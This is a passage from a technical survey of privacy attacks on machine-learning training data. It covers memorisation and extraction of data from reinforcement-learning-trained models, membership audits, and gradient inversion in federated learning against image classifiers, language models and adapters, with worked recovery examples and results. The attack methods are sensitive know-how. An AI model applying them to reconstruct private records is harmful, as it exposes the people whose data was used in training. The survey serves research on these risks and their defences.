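The training examples were Python programs written by another AI model for the experiment. The researchers gave the trained model the first 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences. They counted a match only if a control model that had never seen the examples failed to produce it. This excluded code that is easy to guess without having seen it. After 70 passes over the data, the model had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. The rate stayed below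 1% for a larger model and for other datasets.

The model trained by reinforcement learning had memorised 0.9% of the examples used to train its reward model, compared with 17.6% for a model fine-tuned directly on the same examples. Some examples contained invented file paths that included people's names. The directly fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in half of its completions, while the reinforcement-learning model never did.

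However, reinforcement learning does not reliably erase what a model memorised earlier. Of 319 programs memorised during fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorised after reinforcement learning. Training directly on people's preferences, without a reward model, is simpler but leaked much more than reinforcement learning. Two versions of Google's Gemma model trained this way memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of one set of examples.

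In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public mathematics questions. They prompted the model 100,000 times with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model typically wrote a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions matched training questions word for word, including one that asked for the quotient of two polynomials.

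Pappu and colleagues estimated the share of known prompts that the model could complete. Barbero and colleagues searched the training data for matches to the model's outputs, which shows that leaks happen but doesn't give their rate. The results are compatible because even a 0.5% memorisation rate would mean about 700 memorised questions in the second study's training set of 142,770.

The 2024 study is better evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning itself because its examples were newly written and it had a control model. Mathematics questions, by contrast, circulate widely online, so Open-Reasoner-Zero may have memorised some of them before reinforcement learning began. Barbero and colleagues partly address this by comparing the model with its version from before reinforcement learning. Many training questions had become more probable, in some cases rising from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

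If a question has a probability of 10⁻⁵ in each sample, it has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. At 10⁻¹¹, the chance is about one in a million. A rise from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ can therefore turn a question that an attacker would almost never see into one that will probably appear. But the comparison doesn't include similar questions that were not used in training, so it can't rule out that reinforcement learning made mathematics questions in general more probable. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned a style of question instead of the exact wording.

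The studies also define a leak differently. Barbero and colleagues argue that exact matching misses most of the valuable material. For data from ordinary fine-tuning, they compared the meanings of texts by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. A generated arithmetic question with the same method and answer as a training question, but different wrong choices, scored 0.99 by this measure and 0.70 by a character-based one. By a conservative estimate, character matching found only a tenth of the data that could be extracted.

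This wider definition suits a company that wants to protect an expensive dataset. In the same study, a model trained on questions extracted from a reinforcement-learning model did about as well on mathematics tests as one trained on the real questions. The definition is less suited to personal privacy, because a question with a similar meaning may reveal nothing about a person.

### Membership audits of reinforcement-learning data

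A prompt can leave traces in a model that never reproduces it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, describe a membership test called DIBA that looks for such traces. It applies to models rewarded by an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The auditor has the question, the weights of the finished model and the weights from before reinforcement learning. The test works as follows:

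1. The auditor has both versions of the model answer the question several times.
2. The auditor compares how often each version is correct.
3. The auditor measures how far the probabilities of the tokens in the new answers have moved from those of the older version.
4. A small classifier, trained on questions whose membership is known, combines these measurements into a score.

The researchers tested DIBA on two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, each trained with two reinforcement-learning methods. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training question scores higher than one not used in training, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. DIBA reached 0.71 to 0.84, while older tests designed for models trained to copy a fixed text reached at most 0.65. Those tests check whether training made a particular response more probable, but reinforcement learning doesn't give the model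 a single response to copy.

The result depended heavily on whether the model still had something to learn from a question:

| What happened to the question | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The model's success rate changed or remained partial | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| The model failed every time, before and after | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| The model succeeded every time, before and after | 0.49 to 0.55 |

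This fits the GRPO formula, in which a question that the model always or never answers correctly produces an advantage of zero. It also means a developer could train on a question without leaving much trace of it. The most common false alarms were easy questions that the model had never seen but had become better at answering by training on others.

An auditor needs very few false alarms to make a firm accusation. When Liu and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, DIBA identified between 7% and 15% of the training questions. That estimate is rough because the test covered only about 500 questions, and 0.1% of 500 is less than one. The main results also assume that the auditor has labelled examples from the same source as the private data. DIBA could also detect membership in a vision-language model's training data, with an AUC of about 0.7.

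*Leaky Students* extends this to a related method in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model corrects them token by token. Only the teacher receives a confidential reference answer, such as a doctor's notes on a case. The attack samples new answers from the student and looks for tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability than any of eight comparison models does. The attack's AUC averaged 0.875 across 15 student models, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each model.

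The reference answers had therefore influenced the students through the teacher's corrections. In one mathematics model, a test based on the probability the student assigned to the reference answer had an AUC of only 0.516, so a developer who used it to check for leaks would have missed almost all of the signal. However, the attacker must already have both the question and the reference answer.

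## How can a shared gradient reveal the data behind it?

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz extended model inversion to federated training in *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017). In their attack, a malicious client tries to learn what another client's data look like. Every client receives the shared model, so the attacker can use it as the discriminator of a generative adversarial network and train a generator to produce images that the model assigns to the victim's class. The attacker also adds these images to their own training data under a false label. The mislabeled images introduce errors into the shared model, and the victim's next updates reveal more about the class as they correct those errors.

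The attack produced recognisable digits and faces, but each image represented a class rather than a specific training example. If a class contains only one person's photographs, the image resembles that person, but an image for a class such as "cats" would show no particular cat. A client can hardly recover anything more specific this way, because it receives a model in which everyone's updates are already averaged, whereas the server receives each client's update separately.

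A gradient can contain far more numbers than the data used to compute it. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 11 million weights, so its gradient consists of about 11 million numbers, while a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images contains only 24,576 pixel values. The attacker therefore has hundreds of equations for each unknown pixel value. The attacker also knows the weights at which the client computed the gradient, whereas someone attacking a finished model has not seen most of the weights it passed through during training.

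### When division is enough

Some layers give away their input exactly. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every number in the input x by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more number, the bias b:

z = w · x + b

During training the neuron receives an error signal, δ = ∂L/∂z, which is the rate at which the model's error L changes with z. By the chain rule, the neuron's part of the gradient is

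∂L/∂w = δ x  and  ∂L/∂b = δ

The client sends both the weight gradient and the bias gradient. If δ isn't zero, the server's operator can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient, which cancels δ and leaves x.

If a record is (3, 5) and its error signal is 0.2, the weight gradient is 0.2 × (3, 5) = (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. An attacker can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get the exact record, (3, 5), without any search or prior knowledge. By contrast, in the earlier example of inverting a classifier with two features, the best possible answer matched neither of the two training records.

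A second record, (1, 1), with an error signal of 0.3, adds (0.3, 0.3) to the weight gradient and 0.3 to the bias gradient, bringing the totals to (0.9, 1.3) and 0.5. The same division now gives (1.8, 2.6), a mixture of 40% of the first record and 60% of the second, in proportion to their error signals. Averaging over the batch instead of adding gives the same result, because the batch size also cancels. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls untangling such mixtures the central problem for attacks of this kind.

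Each neuron has its own error signals and so gives a different mixture. In this example, every mixture lies on the line through (3, 5) and (1, 1). For a larger batch, the mixtures lie on a flat surface of higher dimension that passes through all the records. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses this surface to narrow the search for the records. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size, since a moderate overestimate generally did no harm and could even help.

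An attacker can also look for neurons that respond to only one record. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. If a record gives a neuron a negative value, that record adds nothing to the neuron's gradients. Suppose a second neuron responds only to (3, 5). Dividing its gradients gives (3, 5) exactly. From this record, its label and the known weights, the attacker can then compute what the record contributed to the first neuron's gradients, (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and subtract this from the totals. That leaves (0.3, 0.3) and 0.3, which gives the other record, (1, 1).

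Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, repeat this subtraction until no isolated records remain. A neuron separates records with a single flat cut, so it can isolate only those at the outer edge of the batch. Earlier attacks stopped after recovering these, but removing them exposes the inner records. Using a passive server, which only reads the gradient, the repeated attack recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. *SPEAR* (2024), an earlier exact attack by a passive server, worked on batches of up to about 25.

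The result holds only if the first layer is fully connected and followed by ReLU, and the client sends the gradient from a single step. Models that work on tables of records often have such a first layer. Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers instead, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so the attacker can't recover the picture by division.

### Matching the gradient

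Zhu, Liu and Han described a more general method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker looks for data that would have produced the gradient g that the client sent:

1. Start with a random image x′ and a random label y′.
2. Compute the gradient that this guess would produce at the weights the client received.
3. Measure its squared distance from the real gradient, ‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖².
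4. Change x′ and y′ slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and repeat from step 2.

A gradient distance of zero requires data that reproduce one client's gradient, whereas a high class score only shows that an image is typical of its class. Zhu, Liu and Han demonstrated gradient matching on small networks with smooth activation functions, which make the search easier.

A 2020 refinement called iDLG finds the label without a search. A classifier's last layer has one output for each class. With the usual training objective, the error signal is p − 1 at the true class and p at every other class, where p is the probability the model gives to that class, so only the true class has a negative signal. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second is correct, the signals are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, and the attacker can read the label from the signs. For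 a batch, later methods estimate how many records belong to each class. The labels can themselves be sensitive, for example if they record what a customer bought.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues changed the measure of distance in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). They minimised

1 − (∇L(x′, y) · g) / (‖∇L(x′, y)‖ ‖g‖) + α TV(x′)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the search compares only their directions. The length of a gradient depends heavily on how well the model fits the record. In the single-record example, halving the error signal to 0.1 would halve the gradients to (0.3, 0.5) and 0.1 but would not change their direction, and the division would still give (3, 5). The last term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because real photographs are mostly smooth. With these changes, the attack worked on deeper networks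 and larger images.

However, *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) pointed out that the method relied on two strong assumptions. The attacker had to know both the labels and the batch-normalisation statistics, which are averages some networks compute over each batch to rescale their internal values. Clients don't have to send those statistics to the server.

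Total variation is a weak form of prior knowledge. A generator G trained on public images is a stronger form, and the attacker uses it much as Zhang, Jia and colleagues did against face classifiers. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes how the attacker searches for the latent vector z that minimises the distance between ∇L(G(z), y) and g. *Learning to Invert* (2022) instead trained a network on public data to turn gradients directly into records.

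When an attack uses a generator, it is again hard to tell how much of the reconstructed picture comes from the private data. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in a *SoK* on gradient leakage, tried to recover photographs of clocks with a generator trained on ImageNet. The attack reproduced the outline of each clock but not the time it showed. In other pictures, it recovered the background but lost the numbers and text. If an attack recovered the layout of a scanned form but not the writing, it would reveal very little.

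### Batch size, local steps and training stage

*Dealing Doubt* (2024) noted that attacks by passive servers still generally struggled with larger batches and with clients that took several training steps between messages. Two reviews at the 2025 USENIX Security conference examined these limits. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) covered 107 publications in a *SoK* on gradient inversion and concluded that attacks based on matching gradients are most dangerous when clients train a ResNet on small batches and send the gradient after one step. Du and colleagues ran experiments to see what happens as training moves away from those conditions.

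Du and colleagues first varied the number of images and their size. On ResNet-18, the attacks worked well for images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and less well beyond that. The theoretical limit is reached when a batch contains more pixel values than the model has weights, because a different batch can then produce the same gradient. For ResNet-18 and photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, that happens at between 70 and 80 images. They expect the practical limit to be much lower.

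Some protocols average several clients' updates before the server sees them, which has the same effect as a larger batch. If ten clients use 32 images each, the attacker has to separate 320 images.

Next, Du and colleagues let the client take several steps before sending its update. The client had four images from CIFAR-10 or eight from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. The table shows the results in LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them. A lower value means a closer match, and Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

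| Data and attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, search over pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10, search with a generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.161 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-100, search over pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-100, search with a generator | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.151 | 0.185 |

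By four steps, every attack had passed the threshold. The attacker treats the sum of the client's gradients as coming from a single point, so the error grows with every step. Knowing the client's settings didn't help much. When a client split its CIFAR-10 data into ten small batches, the search over pixels reached 0.143 if the attacker knew the batch size and 0.145 if not. The earlier example of a client that takes 240 steps is far outside this range.

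The attacks also worked much better early in training than later. Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers for 100 rounds each and attacked them in every round. With VGG-11, the reconstructions started out fairly close to the originals, but after about 15 rounds their PSNR stayed below 10 decibels, which means a typical error of more than 30% of the brightness range. As training goes on, small changes to the input cause more abrupt changes in the gradient, and the search gets stuck more easily. A phone that joins only one late round may therefore be fairly safe from this kind of attack, but a hospital that takes part in every round sends updates in the early, vulnerable ones too.

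How much a gradient reveals also depends on the network's design. ResNets contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Cutting any one of them made the attack much less effective. On GoogLeNet, an older classifier, an attacker who used only the gradient of one early block, which holds 2.3% of the weights, got a closer match to the original data than one who used the whole gradient (an LPIPS of 0.088 against 0.205). So sending only part of an update doesn't necessarily protect the client.

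*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* tests recent network designs at the image sizes they were designed for. Of five modern ImageNet classifiers, only Swin-T gave partial reconstructions with recognisable structure. The others produced noise or, at best, faint traces of the original colours. The researchers also varied the difficulty step by step to distinguish a failed search from a gradient that didn't contain enough information.

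They argue that many earlier successes came from favourable settings. One of these is inference mode, in which a network uses stored batch-normalisation statistics that the attacker also has. Clients normally train in training mode, where the network computes the statistics from each private batch. They conclude that a passive server does not pose a critical risk of detailed image reconstruction in systems built for performance. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, but their findings agree with those of Du and colleagues.

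However, this conclusion applies only to images. In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority found that the local model weights might contain sensitive information and that gradient inversion could expose it, and the project ended at that point. Evidence about photographs and convolutional networks doesn't show that hospital records are safe, because these records are often stored in tables, and a model for tables may well start with the fully connected layer that makes exact recovery possible.

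### Rough reconstructions and public images

*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) improves the noisy reconstructions that existing attacks produce. The server stays passive, but the attacker has public images similar to the client's. The attacker computes the gradients of these public images and runs an existing attack on them, producing a noisy reconstruction to pair with each original. The attacker then trains a diffusion model on the pairs, about 106,000 in the experiments, to remove the kind of noise that the attack produces, and applies the model to reconstructions of the client's data.

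The table compares the existing attacks with and without this extra step. DreamSim measures visual difference in a way fitted to human judgements, and a lower score means the images look more alike. The ImageNet clients sent one gradient from VGG-16. The face clients trained a ResNet-18 for five passes over 16 images before sending an update.

| Private images | Batch | Measure | Existing attack | With GUIDE |
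|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 256 | PSNR | 12.35 dB | 14.78 dB |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 256 | DreamSim | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Faces, 128 × 128 pixels | 16 | PSNR | 17.78 dB | 19.50 dB |
| Faces, 128 × 128 pixels | 16 | DreamSim | 0.56 | 0.30 |

For faces, DreamSim fell by 46%. The public faces came from the same collection as the private ones but showed different people. When the client's faces came from another collection, the improvement was smaller, with DreamSim falling from 0.54 to 0.37.

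The existing attack hardly depended on batch size, with a DreamSim of 0.58 for four images and 0.60 for 256, whereas Du and colleagues found a limit of about 30 images. The difference in networks probably explains this. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, most of them in fully connected layers, while 256 photographs contain about 39 million pixel values. The attack first separates the mixtures in one of the fully connected layers and then reconstructs the images. ResNet-18 has less than a tenth as many weights and no large fully connected layer.

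These reconstructions are still approximate. A PSNR of 14.78 decibels means a typical error of about 18% of the brightness range. LPIPS got worse on ImageNet, from 0.48 to 0.54, but Carletti and colleagues argue from visual comparisons that LPIPS is a poor guide to privacy loss. For the faces, LPIPS improved to 0.40. That is four times the level at which Du and colleagues call an image unrecognisable, yet Carletti and colleagues think some of the faces may be recognisable. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what counts as a successful attack.

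Neither measure shows whether a viewer could pick out the right person, and the diffusion model may have added plausible features of its own. A matching test like the one Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used would give better evidence.

### A server that alters the model

In the experiments described so far, any server run by the attacker was passive. An active server can choose weights that make the clients' gradients easier to untangle, and it can generally recover more records, and more exactly, than a passive server can. Some early active attacks added a layer at the front of the model, which a client could notice. Newer ones change only the model's weights.

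*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines such weights with a method from signal processing. The altered weights make different records activate different neurons in a fully connected layer deep inside the network. The attacker divides the gradients there to obtain the numbers that entered the layer for each record, but not the record itself. Photographs are compressible because a short list of wave patterns describes most of a picture, as in a JPEG file. To reconstruct the image, the attacker looks for one that agrees with the recovered numbers and has the shortest such list.

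Gong and colleagues compared it with other attacks on a four-layer convolutional network. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels for ImageNet pictures. FedLeak (2025) was the strongest passive attack in the comparison. Robbing the Fed (2022) is an active attack.

| Attack | Server | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients | Passive | 11.45 | 10.75 | failed |
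| FedLeak | Passive | 19.07 | 19.01 | failed |
| Robbing the Fed | Active | 16.58 | 15.20 | 14.86 |
| ARES | Active | 104.89 | 90.72 | 41.61 |

At 105 decibels, the copies are effectively exact. The figure for 256 images is harder to interpret because it is an average in decibels. If the attack copied a third of the images at 100 decibels and recovered the rest at 12, the average would also be about 41. Robbing the Fed was at a disadvantage because the comparison didn't let it add its own layer at the front, as it normally does. The network was also much smaller than the classifiers in the feasibility study, so the table doesn't show how well ARES would work against those.

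Domingo-Ferrer's objection that an attacker can't verify a reconstruction is especially strong for tabular data, because a false row of incomes looks like a true one. Diana and colleagues designed an active attack that lets the attacker check the results. The server divides the range of possible records into thin slices and uses the differences between neighbouring neurons' gradients to get a separate mixture for each slice. The server then has to determine whether a slice contains one record or several.

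To do this, the server repeats the measurement in a later round with different weights, which change the error signals. Suppose a slice contains only (3, 5). Its mixture might change from 0.2 × (3, 5) = (0.6, 1.0) to 0.4 × (3, 5) = (1.2, 2.0), but its direction stays the same. If the slice also contains (1, 1), the mixture might change from (0.9, 1.3) to (1.3, 2.1), which points in a different direction. The full test uses the same effect on several slices at once. A mixture that passes is almost certainly a real record, and the attacker can confirm this without the original data.

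Diana and colleagues tested the attack on a client with 2,048 records from a US income dataset. The client trained a small fully connected network and sent one gradient per round, computed on all its records. The attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and confirmed them all by round 12, with no false records. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even though it was given a helpful fact about the data that a real attacker wouldn't have. After four rounds, that earlier attack had found nearly 1,000 real records, but also about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't tell from the real ones.

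This answers the objection about verification, at least for this kind of network and an active server. It also shows that a large batch alone does not protect the data. But the same client must compute gradients on the same records about a dozen times, so the attack is more practical against a small group of hospitals than against phones that take part once. The cascade attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi needs only one round, and with altered weights it recovered more than 90% of the records in batches of several hundred on many datasets.

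Researchers disagree about how realistic an active server is. Du and colleagues consider the assumption too strong because clients could easily detect a tampered model, and they left such servers out of their experiments. In their review, Carletti and colleagues call this the traditional view but say that newer attacks make changes that are hard to detect. Diana and colleagues assume that clients train on whatever weights they receive without checking them. Checking is difficult because weights normally change from round to round and the client has no independent copy of what the server should have sent.

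## Does gradient inversion work when the shared model is generative?

Clients can jointly train a language model or an image generator as well as a classifier. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have underestimated the danger to language models. The attacks that work on images adapt poorly to text, which consists of discrete tokens.

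Gradient matching adjusts a guess in small steps. Tokens can't be adjusted this way, but an attacker can adjust their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model substitutes for tokens (1,280 numbers per token in GPT-2 Large). The attacker then has to replace each adjusted embedding with the nearest token, which may be the wrong one. Feng and colleagues add that these searches often find the right tokens in the wrong order, because the part of the input that encodes a token's position is weak compared with the part that encodes the token itself.

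### What the gradients give away

The embedding layer is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If the model uses the table only for its input, a training step on "the patient has asthma" produces a non-zero gradient in the rows for those words and zero in every other row. The server's operator can therefore identify the words, but not their order. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged this leak for simple text models. Clients can prevent it by freezing the embedding layer, which means they don't train it or send a gradient for it.

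The attention layers, which let the model combine information from different tokens, leak in another way. An attention layer starts by multiplying the token vectors Z, one row per token, by a weight matrix W to give Q = ZW. As with the fully connected layers discussed earlier, the gradient contains the input:

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ ∂L/∂Q

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the client's token vectors. The attacker doesn't know the weights in the sum, but can use the columns to test whether a given token was in the text.

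Suppose the text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the columns of the gradient are (2, 1, 3), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 3, 3). In every column, the third number is the sum of the first two, so all the columns lie on one plane. The attacker checks which tokens in the vocabulary lie on that plane. The vector (1, 0, 1) does, but (1, 1, 0) is about 1.15 away, so the attacker rejects that token. A token at (1, 1, 2) would pass even though the client never used it, but such false matches are rare in a real model, where the vectors from a short text span only a small part of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

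The test works only if the batch has fewer tokens than there are dimensions. With three independent tokens, the columns in the example would span the whole space and every candidate would pass. The attacker also needs enough independent columns, because the column (2, 1, 3) alone defines a line that contains neither real token.

Discreteness helps the attacker here. Nobody could test every possible photograph, but a vocabulary is a finite list.

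### From TAG to DAGER

The first attacks on text used gradient matching. TAG (2021) applied it to embeddings and added a second measure of the distance between gradients. LAMP (2022) alternated between adjusting the embeddings and reordering the tokens, using a separate language model to favour fluent orderings. FILM (2022) recovered the words from the embedding gradient and used GPT-2's probabilities to arrange them into sentences.

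*DAGER* (2024) introduced the test on attention gradients. The attacker uses the first attention layer to find the tokens and the second to put them in order. In a decoder such as GPT, which processes text from left to right, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker can therefore extend a correct opening one token at a time and test each extension.

An encoder such as BERT processes the whole text at once, so changing one word alters the vectors at every position. The attacker therefore can't check a text's opening words without the rest. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TIGER* that the tokens of two 16-token texts can be arranged in about 1.3 × 10³⁵ ways.

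Many early attacks also relied on convenient settings. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random neurons at each step, which disturbs the gradient. Feng and colleagues found that the published code for earlier attacks usually turned it off. Their attack, GRAB, jointly searches for the text and estimates which neurons were off. With dropout on and the embedding layer frozen, its recovery rate was up to 48.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack's.

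### Several texts in one gradient

A client usually computes one gradient from several texts. This brings the number of tokens closer to the number of dimensions, so the *DAGER* test rejects fewer wrong tokens. It also becomes easy to join the opening of one text to the ending of another. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, designed an attack for this case, in which the server is passive:

1. The attacker splits the attention gradient into the parts that belong to different attention heads, the parallel units within the layer, and keeps the tokens that fit well across several heads.
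2. The attacker assembles these tokens into candidate sentences with a beam search that favours fluent text and a good fit with the second layer's gradient.
3. The attacker computes the gradient that each candidate sentence would produce, picks the one closest to the observed gradient, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on the remainder.

The third step resembles how Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi removed recovered records from a gradient one by one. Leaving out this step worsened Li and Li's results more than leaving out any other part.

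They tested the attack on GPT-J-6B, a decoder with 6 billion weights, using IMDB film reviews cut to at most 512 tokens. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure single-word overlap between the recovered text and the original on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attack | 1 review | 2 reviews | 4 reviews | 8 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 31.9 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| GRAB | 46.1 | 38.1 | 33.1 | 19.7 |
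| *DAGER* | 99.2 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 69.3 |
| SOMP | 99.5 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 88.4 |

*DAGER* recovered a single long review almost perfectly, so the difficulty comes from mixing texts rather than their length. In one batch of four, it returned the same sentence twice and missed another review's ending. The gap between SOMP and *DAGER* widens on a stricter score, which the paper calls ROUGE-2 (overlap in pairs of words) in one table and ROUGE-L (the longest sequence of words in the right order) in another. For eight reviews, SOMP scored 73.5 and *DAGER* 39.2. For 16, the scores were 76.4 and 31.6. Li and Li also report recovering meaningful text from batches of 128 on both GPT-J-6B and the newer Qwen3-8B.

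The attack takes little compute on a small model. With GPT-2 and 16 reviews, it took 11 to 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card, depending on how widely it searched.

The attacker must know the model's design, its current weights and the number of texts in the batch, but doesn't need the labels, because a fixed stand-in label gives nearly the same ranking of candidates. The labels suggest that the clients were tuning the language model to classify reviews rather than write them.

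SOMP also worked after long local training, which had made the attacks on images fail. Du and colleagues could no longer recover recognisable pictures after four local steps. Li and Li had a client fine-tune GPT-2 on short film reviews before sending an update, and SOMP still reached a ROUGE-1 score of about 95 after ten passes over the data and 95.7 after 20. This is probably because token embeddings hardly change during fine-tuning, so the gradients from all the steps, and their sum, lie in nearly the same space. A lower learning rate, which changes the weights even less, raised the score to 99.8.

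### Rounding and noise

*DAGER* accepts a token only if its vector lies within a small fixed distance of the space, so a slight error in the gradient can make it reject every real token. Kalikman and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a gradual search. The attacker starts from a random embedding, moves it towards the space and then chooses the nearest token. The search adds up the distances in the first 15 layers, so an error in one layer matters less. It runs from 500 starting points and takes up to 3,000 steps from each.

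They tested it on Gemma 3 4B, a Google decoder model, with gradients from next-token prediction. The private texts were 16-token Wikipedia passages. In the table of ROUGE-1 scores, the noise level is the standard deviation of the random number added to each entry of the gradient.

| Texts in the batch | Attack | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *DAGER* | 93.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
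| 1 | TIGER | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 8 | *DAGER* | 85.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | TIGER | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Ordinary training can round gradients even when nobody adds noise as a defence. When the client stored its gradients in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, TIGER's score for four texts fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, while *DAGER*'s fell to zero. Part of *DAGER*'s drop may come from its settings, because Kalikman and colleagues kept its limit for the first layer at 0.00001, and a looser limit might have let some real tokens through. Even so, a failed attack by *DAGER* is poor evidence that a client's gradients are safe.

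The number of texts again mattered more than their length. At a noise level of 0.00005, TIGER scored 91.2 on one text of 128 tokens but 39.7 on eight texts of 16 tokens, which also total 128. TIGER can't recover the last token of any text because no later prediction depends on it, so the scores exclude that token.

For encoders, TIGER has to search for all the tokens together. Without noise, it scored 90.8 on EmbeddingGemma 300M, a small encoder, for one text of 16 tokens and 60.3 for 16 such texts. For a single text of 256 tokens, it scored 64.5 on ROUGE-1 but only 26.5 on ROUGE-L, so it found many of the right words but often put them in the wrong order.

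Low ROUGE-1 scores on long texts are weak evidence of leakage. LAMP's score on the encoder rose from 9.8 for one text of 16 tokens to 26.8 for one of 256, probably because any two long texts share common words. TIGER may therefore have recovered little private information when it scored 19.4 on eight noisy texts.

The attacker must know the model's design and weights, the number of texts and the exact length of each. Public text helps the attacker choose good starting points, but it doesn't have to resemble the client's text. Starting points based on film reviews worked as well on the Wikipedia passages as ones based on Wikipedia.

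### Training only small adapters

Clients often lack the computing power to train every weight of a large language model, so they may freeze the model and train only adapters, small layers inserted into it. The client then sends no gradients for the attention layers, which *DAGER* needs. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* that the adapter gradients still leak training data.

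An adapter passes each token's vector through a bottleneck, a fully connected layer with fewer outputs than inputs, and then expands it. If an adapter comes directly after the embedding layer, an attacker can divide each bottleneck neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient to get a mixture of the client's token embeddings. The attacker then tests whether each vocabulary token's embedding lies in the space that these mixtures span, which gives an unordered bag of words. The attacker builds sentences from these words, discards those that are ungrammatical or incoherent, and checks the rest against the gradient of the next adapter.

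For batches of up to eight texts, the attack scored above 99 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 with BERT, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B. The texts were short, averaging about 8 words in CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics, and about 20 in two sets of film reviews. With Qwen2.5-7B, the attack recovered batches of 128 perfectly from all three collections. With GPT-2 Large, it did the same for CoLA, but its score on the film reviews fell from about 100 for batches of 32 to zero for batches of 64.

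The size of the bottleneck probably explains this sudden failure. Chen and colleagues prove that the attacker can identify no more different tokens than the bottleneck has neurons. The bottleneck in GPT-2 Large had 640 neurons. Roughly 600 tokens appear in 32 film reviews, and roughly 1,200 in 64. Beyond the limit, there are too few mixtures to determine the space, as with the single column in the earlier example, and even the real tokens fail the test. The CoLA sentences are shorter, and a repeated token needn't count each time. Qwen2.5-7B has a much wider bottleneck.

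A narrower adapter therefore leaks less, but training fewer weights isn't enough to protect the client. The attacker must know the frozen model's weights, which is easy if the clients started from a public model.

The result applies to models with an adapter directly after the embedding layer. It doesn't cover LoRA, a popular method that adds small correction matrices to the model's existing weights. Chen and colleagues also ran only the first two transformer layers of each model, partly because their graphics card couldn't hold the rest.

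### Diffusion models

In diffusion training, the gradient depends on the image, the random noise that the client mixes into it and the time step t, which sets the amount of noise. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values and the noise has as many, so an attacker who knows neither must find twice as many numbers as in an attack on a classifier. The attacker must also find t, which typically has 1,000 possible values.

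The time step also affects how accurately the attacker can recover the image. At a late step, the client may shrink the pixel values to a tenth of their original size before adding the noise. An error of 0.01 in the attacker's estimate of the noisy image then becomes an error of 0.1 in the recovered image, even if the attacker knows the noise exactly.

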